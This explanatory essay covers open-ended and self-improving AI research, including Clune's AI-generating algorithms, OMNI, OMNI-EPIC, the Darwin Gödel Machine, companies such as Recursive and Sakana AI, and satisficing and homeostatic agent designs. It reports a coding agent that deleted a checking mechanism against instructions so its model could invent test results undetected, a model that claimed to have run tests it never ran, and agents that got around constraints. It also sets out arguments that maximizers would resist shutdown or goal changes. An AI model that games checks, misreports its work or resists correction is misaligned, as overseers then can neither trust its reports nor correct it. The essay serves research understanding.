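Clune argues that his approach could easily use as much computing power as becomes available. He cites the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, who observed that simple methods that can use massive computation tend to win in the long run. Clune said that if vastly more computing power appeared overnight, he would be much more confident that his approach would be the first to produce general intelligence. But Sutton's observation applies equally well to training ever larger networks on human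 text, so it gives no particular reason to expect generated environments to succeed.

### What evolution proves

Clune calls evolution an existence proof. A simple process with no designer and no goal has already produced human minds, so he regards this kind of process as the only approach certain to work. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish how much computation a program would need to do the same, and Clune gives no figure.

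In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that existed between the first neurons and modern humans performed about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations over about a billion years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. Cotra's total is about 200 trillion times larger. If the computation used in training runs grew fourfold every year, it would take about 24 years to reach that total.

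Cotra's figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. It counts only nervous systems, whereas a program would also have to simulate the bodies and surroundings that nature provided. On the other hand, a program could leave out immune systems and digestion, which evolution also had to develop. Clune predicts that researchers will find the principles that made evolution work and use them to save orders of magnitude of computation. To fit evolution's work into a training run the size of Grok 4's, they would have to save about 14 orders of magnitude. Clune's own example of the bacteria suggests that selecting directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do, would fail as a way to save computation.

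The estimate is also based on a planet where intelligence did arise. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion. If it is one in a billion, a designer who copied the process faithfully should expect to need about a billion attempts, which raises the expected computation from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

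Some evidence from Earth avoids part of this problem. Octopuses and crows can solve fairly complicated problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Humans could have existed even if octopuses and crows had turned out stupid, so the animals' abilities are evidence that this degree of intelligence is not a fluke once animals with simple nervous systems exist. We can't infer from them how likely the earlier steps were, such as the origin of life, or how likely the later step to language and science was, which only one surviving species has taken.

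The existence proof applies only to evolution on Earth, and open-endedness alone is not enough to produce general intelligence. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, open-ended for human players, but it can only play Go. Clune gives the example of an algorithm that endlessly invents music and never produces general AI. He adds that an AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended, because a designer could set it to stop once it had produced an AI that passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

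### Is open-endedness essential?

Hughes and colleagues nevertheless argue that open-endedness is necessary for intelligence beyond the human level. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People, both individually and as societies, accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
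3. A system that surpasses people across the board must be able to do this too, so it must be open-ended.
4. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because such an observer eventually has nothing left to learn from it.
5. Making the dataset larger is unlikely to help. Developers may run out of good text and images, and people seldom record in full how their discoveries came about.
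6. A superhuman system will therefore have to create and test its own knowledge, as scientists do, and learn which data to learn from.

The first three steps concern what a superhuman intelligence can do. They are plausible if research is one of the tasks, but a system that can make discoveries won't necessarily keep making them forever. It could do research better than any human and still stop once it had answered the question it was given.

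The claim that every superhuman intelligence is open-ended also depends on who the observer is. If a system's artifacts became too complex for people to understand, it would no longer be open-ended for them, but it could still be superhuman. With human observers, the claim can therefore hold only for systems that people can follow. It could still hold for every superhuman intelligence if the AI were its own observer, which the definition permits, but it would then no longer imply that people learn anything from the system.

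Hughes and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the fourth step. A language model's output depends on its prompt as well as its training data, so a prompt could lead it to combine ideas in new ways. They think this could in principle continue in an open-ended way if something outside the model could tell valid combinations from invalid ones. Developers also retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' interactions with people.

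The last two steps concern how to build the system, and they support a weaker conclusion than "essential". Hughes and colleagues think it is unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect a sufficient fixed dataset in advance, but they don't claim that such a dataset is impossible. Even if a superhuman intelligence has to be capable of open-ended discovery, its training might not have to be open-ended. A student can learn from a fixed set of textbooks and later make discoveries that aren't in them.

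On method, then, they are defending the claim about speed. They predict that the fastest path will combine open-ended algorithms with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as language models.

### The rival explanation

The most general AI systems of 2025 and 2026 came from training large networks to predict human text, and often images, rather than from a population of agents in generated worlds. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make the models more useful and better at problems whose answers a program can check.

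The Chinese company DeepSeek described a clear example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model already trained on a huge body of text and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model's average score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned its own approach to the problems, but people had designed the network and supplied the problems and the text.

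Training on human writing may be a simpler explanation of how AI became general. Human writing covers medicine, law, cooking, computer code and thousands of other subjects, so a network that learns to predict it has to learn something about all of them. The network does not have to rediscover this knowledge by surviving in a series of artificial environments.

Defenders of open-endedness can correctly reply that human culture is itself an open-ended process, and that language models inherited its results. But bicycles and vaccines are also products of that process, and this origin doesn't show that AI developers have to run an open-ended process of their own.

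Hughes and colleagues expected in 2024 that progress from scaling on passive data alone would soon level off. Later models aren't a clean test of this prediction, because their developers combined scaling with much more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is closer to what Hughes and colleagues recommend, since the model tries things and learns from the results. But if people supply a fixed set of problems, the model has nothing left to learn from them once it can solve them all.

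Clune partly anticipated the importance of human data. In 2019 he suggested connecting an environment generator to the internet so it could make tasks from videos, textbooks and existing tests. But he also described his approach as a bet that AI would become general in simulated worlds before moving into ours. In practice, training on human data came first and produced much of AI's generality.

It is hard to say whether this counts against Clune's prediction, because he allowed for a result in between. He wrote that if a few simple parts were enough and the system learned everything else, that would look more like his approach than the manual one. Large language models fit this description fairly well, even though nobody generated environments to train the early ones. Because Clune could count this outcome as a success, his prediction is difficult to refute.

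### Self-improving AI in 2026

Recent work looks more like Clune's pillars. Developers use models to generate tasks and whole worlds for other agents, and to write and test changes to AI software. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing.

In April 2026, Clune gave a talk titled *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. He used the same title for a lecture in August, and he wrote in the abstract that foundation models create new opportunities for open-ended and AI-generating algorithms. His planned topics included programs that design AI agents and programs that carry out research. The aim is still an agent that never stops learning and innovating, but the starting point is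 now a model that has learned from people.

Clune has also co-founded a company, Recursive, to pursue this aim with Tim Rocktäschel, who worked with Hughes on the 2024 paper. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company expects the "fastest path to superintelligence" to be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. It plans to start with AI research and then move to other sciences. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* describes a cycle in which the AI proposes an idea, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment.

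On its website, Recursive repeats two of Clune's arguments from 2019, that AI-driven methods have been replacing hand-designed ones and that biological and cultural evolution produced human intelligence. It also says that these processes have no ceiling and will keep innovating forever, which nobody can confirm by observation.

Starting from human knowledge weakens the objection about compute, because a program that begins with a language model doesn't have to repeat the billion years of evolution that led to language. Cotra's figure therefore doesn't apply to it. But the existence proof doesn't apply either, since evolution didn't begin with a trained language model. The closest precedent is science, where human scientists have always judged the results.

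Clune gives self-improving AI a probability of about 10% within two years and 50% within five, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. He compares self-improving AI today to AI image generation a decade ago and says that solutions to all the obstacles already exist but need refinement. Clune knows the field well, but he also runs a company that depends on this forecast.

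Other researchers Schlak interviewed see larger gaps. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, thinks the real leap will come when AI can act in the physical world as well as a human. Robots could then build more robots and improve their own hardware. Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on the subject at Stanford in 2026, says self-improvement still depends on people. An AI can improve small parts of its own software, such as code that affects how fast a model trains, but people decide which parts it works on.

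Yang thinks the main gap is verification, the AI's ability to judge its own results. At Anthropic, for example, AI writes more than 80% of the code for the company's AI systems, but according to Schlak, developers still have to check it line by line. If an AI can't tell a good change from a bad one, the process may stop after the first cycle.

Verification alone would also not make the process open-ended. A program could reliably check whether each change makes training faster and keep making changes until it can find no more that do. To continue after that, it would need a way to determine what else is worth improving. This is close to the question Clune left open in 2019 when he asked what an environment generator should be rewarded for.

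## What have language models added to open-ended search?

Researchers have tried using a language model to answer Clune's question of which tasks are worth inventing. People often write about what excites or bores them, so a model trained on their writing may recognize interesting tasks even though nobody has found a formula for what makes a task interesting.

Novelty is easy to produce. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a program that selects tasks only for these qualities might never move on. Researchers have tried many formulas for how interesting a task is, but Zhang and colleagues argue that searches end up exploiting them. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

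A language model can help by proposing sensible changes to a program or task, and by judging whether the result is interesting.

### Proposing changes

Random changes can work for the weights of a network, but deleting a random character from a computer program will probably break it. Evolution through Large Models, a method Lehman, Stanley and colleagues developed at OpenAI, uses a language model trained on code to modify the program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes such models as intelligent mutation operators. They tend to make changes a programmer might make, so more of the modified programs work. AlphaEvolve and Rainbow Teaming also use language models to vary what they have stored.

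Language models tend to repeat themselves, however. At Lila Sciences, Joel Simon is designing software that could record a model's earlier ideas and prompt the model for different ones, which would give it a kind of archive.

### Judging which tasks are interesting

OMNI, short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, uses a language model as the judge. It chooses the tasks on which an agent trains:

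1. It tests the agent regularly and calculates its learning progress on each task, meaning the recent change in its success rate.
2. It gives more weight to tasks with more learning progress. An impossible task gets almost none, because the success rate stays at zero.
3. It tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well, and asks which others people would find interesting to learn next.
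4. It multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001, then turns all the weights into probabilities.

Suppose making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.2 and collecting seven pieces of wood has a weight of 0.8. Without the language model, the agent would practise making a pickaxe 20% of the time. If the model labels the wood task boring, that task's weight falls to 0.0008, and the agent practises making a pickaxe 99.6% of the time.

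Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, they picked 15 interesting tasks, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting different amounts of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. In BabyAI, a grid world, the agent had 1,364 possible sets of instructions to follow. AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones during training. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

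| World | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI learned more tasks in total even though it rarely practised the boring ones. This is probably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect seven pieces.

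The researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring, and GPT-3 did almost as well as an oracle built to give the right answers. It also handled cases where the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. This shows that the model can recognize a near-duplicate, but spotting a promising task that nobody has labelled is harder.

The kitchen experiment comes closer to that, but its comparison is less fair. GPT-4 suggested tasks meant to be both interesting and learnable, such as picking up a knife, while the other two methods drew on random tasks that were often too difficult. Much of OMNI's lead may therefore come from GPT-4 suggesting tasks that the agent could learn.

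Goodhart's law still applies when a language model judges what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues expect that training a task generator to score well with the judge would eventually make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting. They suggest correcting the judge with more human feedback as often as necessary.

### Writing new environments

OMNI selected tasks in worlds that people had already built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the environments as well. Its program keeps an archive of tasks its agents have learned or failed to learn. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one. A model then writes Python code for a physics simulator, including the objects, the reward and a test for success.

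Before any training, a language model compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from a copy of the agent that learned the most similar earlier task. If the agent fails, the program can modify the task and try again.

In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The program then combined both features in one bridge, and the robot learned to cross that too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the box. The robot completed 16 tasks in this run and failed six.

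Faldor and colleagues compared the full program with one version that had no archive and another that ignored interest. To measure variety, they skipped the training and assumed that agents would succeed at everything. They placed each task on a two-dimensional map according to its description and code, and counted the occupied squares. The full program covered significantly more squares than either alternative, but they ran each version only three times. Even if all three runs of the full program beat all three of an alternative, that would happen by chance 1 time in 20 if the two methods were equally good.

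They also ran each version five times with training and extended the measure of progress from *Enhanced POET* so that a task counted only if agents solved it and a language model rated it interesting compared with the earlier ones. The total kept rising until the runs ended, and the full program scored highest. But the program had already used a language model to select its tasks, so this measure was bound to favour it. The tests for success were also unreliable, agreeing with human judgments only 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 people.

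Faldor and colleagues found no matches online for the program's environments, but they could not rule out that it recreates environments from its training data. A task that is new to the archive can therefore still be familiar to people. They hypothesize that longer runs could continue endlessly, but their runs were too short to test this.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses open-ended search to improve coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and edits software. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

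Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its instructions, its tools and the procedure for using them. The agents can rewrite this code but not the model itself. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The program selects parents from an archive of agents.
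2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that a parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. The program discards it if it can no longer edit code.
5. The remaining agents enter the archive and attempt more tasks for a more accurate score. On one of the two benchmarks, this means 50 more, and another 140 for the strongest agents.

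The rule for entering the archive is a minimal criterion, since even an agent with a poor score stays as long as it can edit code. The choice of parents does depend on the score. If an agent solves a fraction α of the tasks and has n working offspring, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive contains three agents. Agent A solves 50% of the tasks and has four working offspring, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1. Agent B solves 30% and has no working offspring, which gives it a weight of about 0.119. Agent C solves 20% and also has none, so its weight is about 0.047. Their chances are 37.5%, 44.7% and 17.8%, so B is the most likely parent even though A has the best score.

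Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + n) a novelty bonus, but it measures how little the search has used an agent, not how different the agent is from the others. Unlike OMNI, the search doesn't use a language model to judge what is interesting. It also has a limited target, because an agent that solves every task can no longer become a parent.

### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the same as the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organizers. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

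Many of the improvements were ordinary software engineering. Agents began to view selected lines of a file and replace single passages instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model pick the best.

The researchers then removed or changed parts of the method. These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
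|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, modifies only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad change holds back everything that follows, so that version is a weak baseline. Always choosing the best agent is a stronger one, and the full method still beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench. The winning agent's ancestry suggests why, as it twice includes an agent that scored lower than its parent but later led to one better than all its predecessors. A search for immediate improvement would have passed over these stepping stones.

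Self-modification also helped. With the full method, 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes. This supports the researchers' assumption that a better coding agent is also better at modifying itself.

The Polyglot comparisons are less certain. The subset had only 50 tasks, so the gap between 38% and 30% is four tasks. Choosing the best agent by its score on those tasks also favours lucky agents. This probably explains why the winner fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full benchmark while the original agent's score barely changed. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result is repeatable, but every run has the same selection bias.

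One run of the full method on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the one without self-modification each cost about $10,000. Some of the full method's advantage may have come from its larger budget.

The new code sometimes worked well with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the same model improved only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot gain is too small to show much.

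### An agent that disabled the check

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the method to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none. The researchers' software recorded every real use of a tool with special markers. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. The maximum score was 2.

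After 150 iterations, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2 by keeping better records and removing invented tool use from the model's text. Another scored 2 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the model could still invent test results without the check detecting them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. A high score normally makes an agent more likely to become a parent, so a successful trick could spread to many descendants unless somebody reads the code. The researchers found no sign of agents memorizing answers in the main experiments, although o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it suggested improvements. Gains on a benchmark that the search had not used support that finding.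 The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%.

### Later self-improving agents

An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to its value as a parent, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that solves 30% of the tasks but has descendants that solve 50% could then rank above one that solves 40% and has descendants that do no better. This approach tries to measure directly how good a stepping stone an agent is, but it only works once the agent has some descendants.

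The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. It does not need a long search beforehand.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search process, including its rule for choosing parents, stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues thought that improving it too might require exponentially more computation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says that Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and calls such systems "fully open-ended". Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is open-ended only if its output stays novel and learnable for an observer, which an editable procedure doesn't guarantee.

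### Agents and open-ended research

Most research questions don't come with a clear score, as coding benchmarks do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent is given the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review its answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

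They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data encounters data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing time for experiments.

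The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with ideas similar to the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. The agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, yet both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

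This evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

The agents could not return to abandoned ideas, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive. An archive of research directions might help, but these experiments did not test one. Such a search would also need a reliable way to judge research. It is encouraging that the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether those reviewers would have recognized a good one.

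### Companies pursuing open-ended AI

Clune's company, Recursive, emerged publicly in May 2026. GV, a venture capital firm that co-led the $650 million investment, says the company was valued at $4.65 billion and is building systems that will identify their own limitations, write their own benchmarks and rewrite their own code. The first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs".

These are an investor's descriptions of a plan, and GV's announcement reports no experiments. The published evidence comes from the founders' and employees' earlier work, including Rainbow Teaming and the Darwin Gödel Machine. People supplied the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent that can disable a check written by someone else could presumably also write an easy check for itself, so the company will need an external way to test its system.

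Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026. In the announcement, the company says that its ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants, and that another system, ShinkaEvolve, solved an optimization problem with only 150 samples. It has also used language models to discover better ways of training language models. The company plans to build a repeating cycle in which agents rewrite and verify the models they run on, but has not yet done so.

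Sakana AI also developed the AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, and described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Kirgis and colleagues report that three papers by an earlier version entered blind review at a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider such reviews weak evidence because reviewers often disagree and developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Sakana AI acknowledges that its self-improving systems have passed benchmarks and then failed in use, and that agents have found ways around their constraints.

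Stanley's team at Lila Sciences has nine people. The company's projects include mRNA medicines and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. The team planned to release papers in the fall of 2026, along with a white paper on topics such as generating ideas and judging how interesting they are. The company's September profile of the team describes these plans but gives no experimental results.

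Lila can use automated laboratories to test whether a crystal suggested by its models has the predicted properties. This is a firmer check than another language model's opinion, but it doesn't show which crystals are interesting. Thomas Sheppard, a member of the team, once worked for a synthetic diamond company. Further study there showed that some samples the company would normally have thrown away as low quality were the ones it needed.

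## What are satiable and bounded agents meant to do?

The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a check got full marks because the score was a faulty measure of what the researchers wanted. Some safety researchers expect faults like this in almost any goal people write down, and they worry about a much more capable agent pursuing a faulty goal as hard as it can. They have therefore proposed satiable agents, which stop once they have enough, and bounded agents, which limit how hard or how far they optimize, even if they could always get more of what they want.

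### The case against maximizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximizer that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose the program can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Expected profit | Damage that the goal leaves out | Chance that a careful human trader would choose it |
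|---|---:|---|---:|
| Buy government bonds | 2 | None | About 60% |
| Buy a mix of shares | 5 | None | About 40% |
| Manipulate prices | 100 | A market crash | 1 in a million |

A maximizer manipulates prices. If it could choose only between the bonds and the shares, the fault in its goal would make no difference, because its owner would also prefer the more profitable plan. But it looks for the highest profit from any plan, and very high profits are more likely to come from plans the owner would hate.

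The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the danger goes beyond a single bad plan. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and control over other people's decisions.
2. An agent can't pursue its goal after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
3. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. As Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, summarize Omohundro's point, the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it.
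4. A maximizer always gains from a little more, so these reasons never run out.
5. A capable maximizer with a slightly wrong goal would therefore compete with people for resources and resist correction.

This argument is about what an ideal maximizer would have reason to do. It doesn't show that any particular trained system is a maximizer, or that one could carry out such plans. Proposals for satiable agents mostly target the fourth step by setting a level beyond which the agent gains nothing. Bounded agents may still prefer extreme plans, but they are designed to choose them rarely.

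### Satisficing

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people don't usually search for the best option but settle for one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe satisficing programs as ones that deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level".

Simon was interested in the limits of time and thought, not in safety. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) illustrates his idea with an urn of numbered balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, puts each one back and records the highest number so far. Each draw raises the expected result, but by less than the one before. In their example, the numbers run from 1 to 10 and each draw costs 0.02, so it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

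An agent that stops searching for this reason may still be unsafe. It stops because further search would take too much computation, so it would search longer if it had more computing power. Bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's term for doing as well as possible with the available computer, has the same problem. A faster computer would make a bounded-optimal agent better at pursuing the same faulty goal.

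Safety researchers therefore usually discuss a threshold for the outcome. If U is utility, the agent's measure of how good an outcome is, and τ is the threshold, the agent accepts any plan a for which

E[U(a)] ≥ τ.

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. With utility equal to profit and a threshold of 4, the trading program rejects the bonds but accepts both buying the shares and manipulating prices. The rule treats all acceptable plans as equally good, so the choice depends on which one the program finds first. If it tries ordinary plans first, it will probably buy the shares and stop, but its goal gives it no reason to try them first. Similarly, the score gave the agent that disabled the check no reason to prefer an honest repair that also earned full marks.

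Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer could also turn itself into a maximizer, or build one. If a satisficer needs to earn only 4, running a profit-maximizing program that would earn 100 easily meets that threshold. The satisficer could choose this without valuing a maximizer for its own sake, because building one is a convenient way to do well enough.

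Tětek and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. They consider an agent that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best, where each time step is worth between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes each later step count for less. After t steps, the agent's loss compared with one that had not modified itself can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

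Suppose ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The most that any agent can obtain from a given moment onwards is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Losing all of it from 66 steps from now onwards lowers the present value by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is less than 0.01, so the agent may accept a change to itself that makes it worthless 66 steps later, whereas a perfect maximizer would refuse it.

This is a worst-case result. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate. Their agent's standard also depends on the best available action, whereas Simon's aspiration level can be fixed. Still, their result shows that tolerating slightly imperfect choices can do a lot of damage if one of those choices changes how the agent makes all later ones.

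Bostrom's objection applies to a slightly different design, a maximizer with a limit on its utility. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has made at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After making them, it may be 99.9% sure it counted correctly. Counting again could raise its confidence to 99.99%, and its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. It could then build better sensors, make spare paperclips and guard them against theft. Each step adds less than the last, but the agent always has something to gain.

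A true satisficer avoids this problem if it accepts any plan with, for example, a 95% chance of success. But the objection about indifference applies again, because taking over the factory's security system might also meet that threshold. A designer who fixes one of these problems can easily run into the other.

Satisficing also limits what an agent achieves. The trading program would stop at a profit of 5 even if another safe plan would earn 8. Defenders can reply that many tasks have a point at which people are content, and that the owner can raise the threshold if they want more. But raising the threshold works only while ordinary plans can still meet it. With a threshold of 50, the only acceptable plan in the table is to manipulate prices.

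### Aspiration-based policies

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have developed policies for agents that aim for a target rather than try to pass a minimum. The owner specifies the average result they want, as a number or a range. The agent chooses a mixture of actions that gives this average, then adjusts the target for its next decision based on what has happened.

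If the trading program has a target of 4, it can buy bonds with probability 1/3 and shares with probability 2/3, for an expected profit of (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 5) = 4. It has no reason to prefer a profit of 100, which is far above the target.

However, the target alone doesn't rule out the harmful plan. The program could also get an average of 4 by buying bonds 98% of the time and manipulating prices 2% of the time. Heitzig and his colleagues therefore add separate safety criteria, such as a preference for predictable results, to choose among the policies that meet the target. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, the agent then has a reason to choose the mild option, but somebody has to define criteria that distinguish it from the harmful one. The agent also deliberately passes up better results. Its designers consider this the purpose of the method, because an agent that doesn't need the highest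 possible score has many more plans to choose from and can pick a safer one.

### Drives with a set point

Living things also keep quantities such as their temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Each quantity has a target level, called a set point, and too much is as bad as too little. Researchers have used this idea to design rewards for artificial agents.

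Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an agent's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance. If hᵢ is the level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H is the list of all the levels, and m and n determine how strongly the agent reacts to large deviations. If an action changes the levels by K, the reward is

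r = D(H) − D(H + K).

If a single quantity has a set point of 10 and a current level of 7, and m = n = 1, the distance is 3. A meal that adds 3 brings the level to 10 and the distance to 0, so the reward is 3. A second meal of the same size brings the level to 13, which is 3 away from the set point, so the reward is −3. This agent has a reason not to eat the second meal, whereas a satisficer already above its threshold would merely have no reason to eat it.

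Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent maximizes these rewards by staying as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. If Dₜ is the distance at time t, the discounted rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The agent can't change D₀, the distance it starts with, so it can earn more only by keeping the later distances small. Distances are never negative, so the total can't exceed D₀. In the example, the agent can never earn more than 3 in total, however much food it finds. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the agent starts and ends, and the agent could almost starve along the way without lowering it.

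Most organisms must satisfy several needs at once. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes agents in a grid world with several resources. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful can meet its need for that resource, but its levels of the others gradually fall.

The formula can also give an agent more reward for balancing its needs. With m = n = 2, it gives the ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 3 units short of water, so it is √18, or about 4.24, from its set points. If it can collect only 3 units and takes only food, the distance falls to 3. If it takes 1 unit of food and 2 of water, the distance falls to √5, or about 2.24, so the balanced choice earns more reward. With m = n = 1, both choices would leave a distance of 3.

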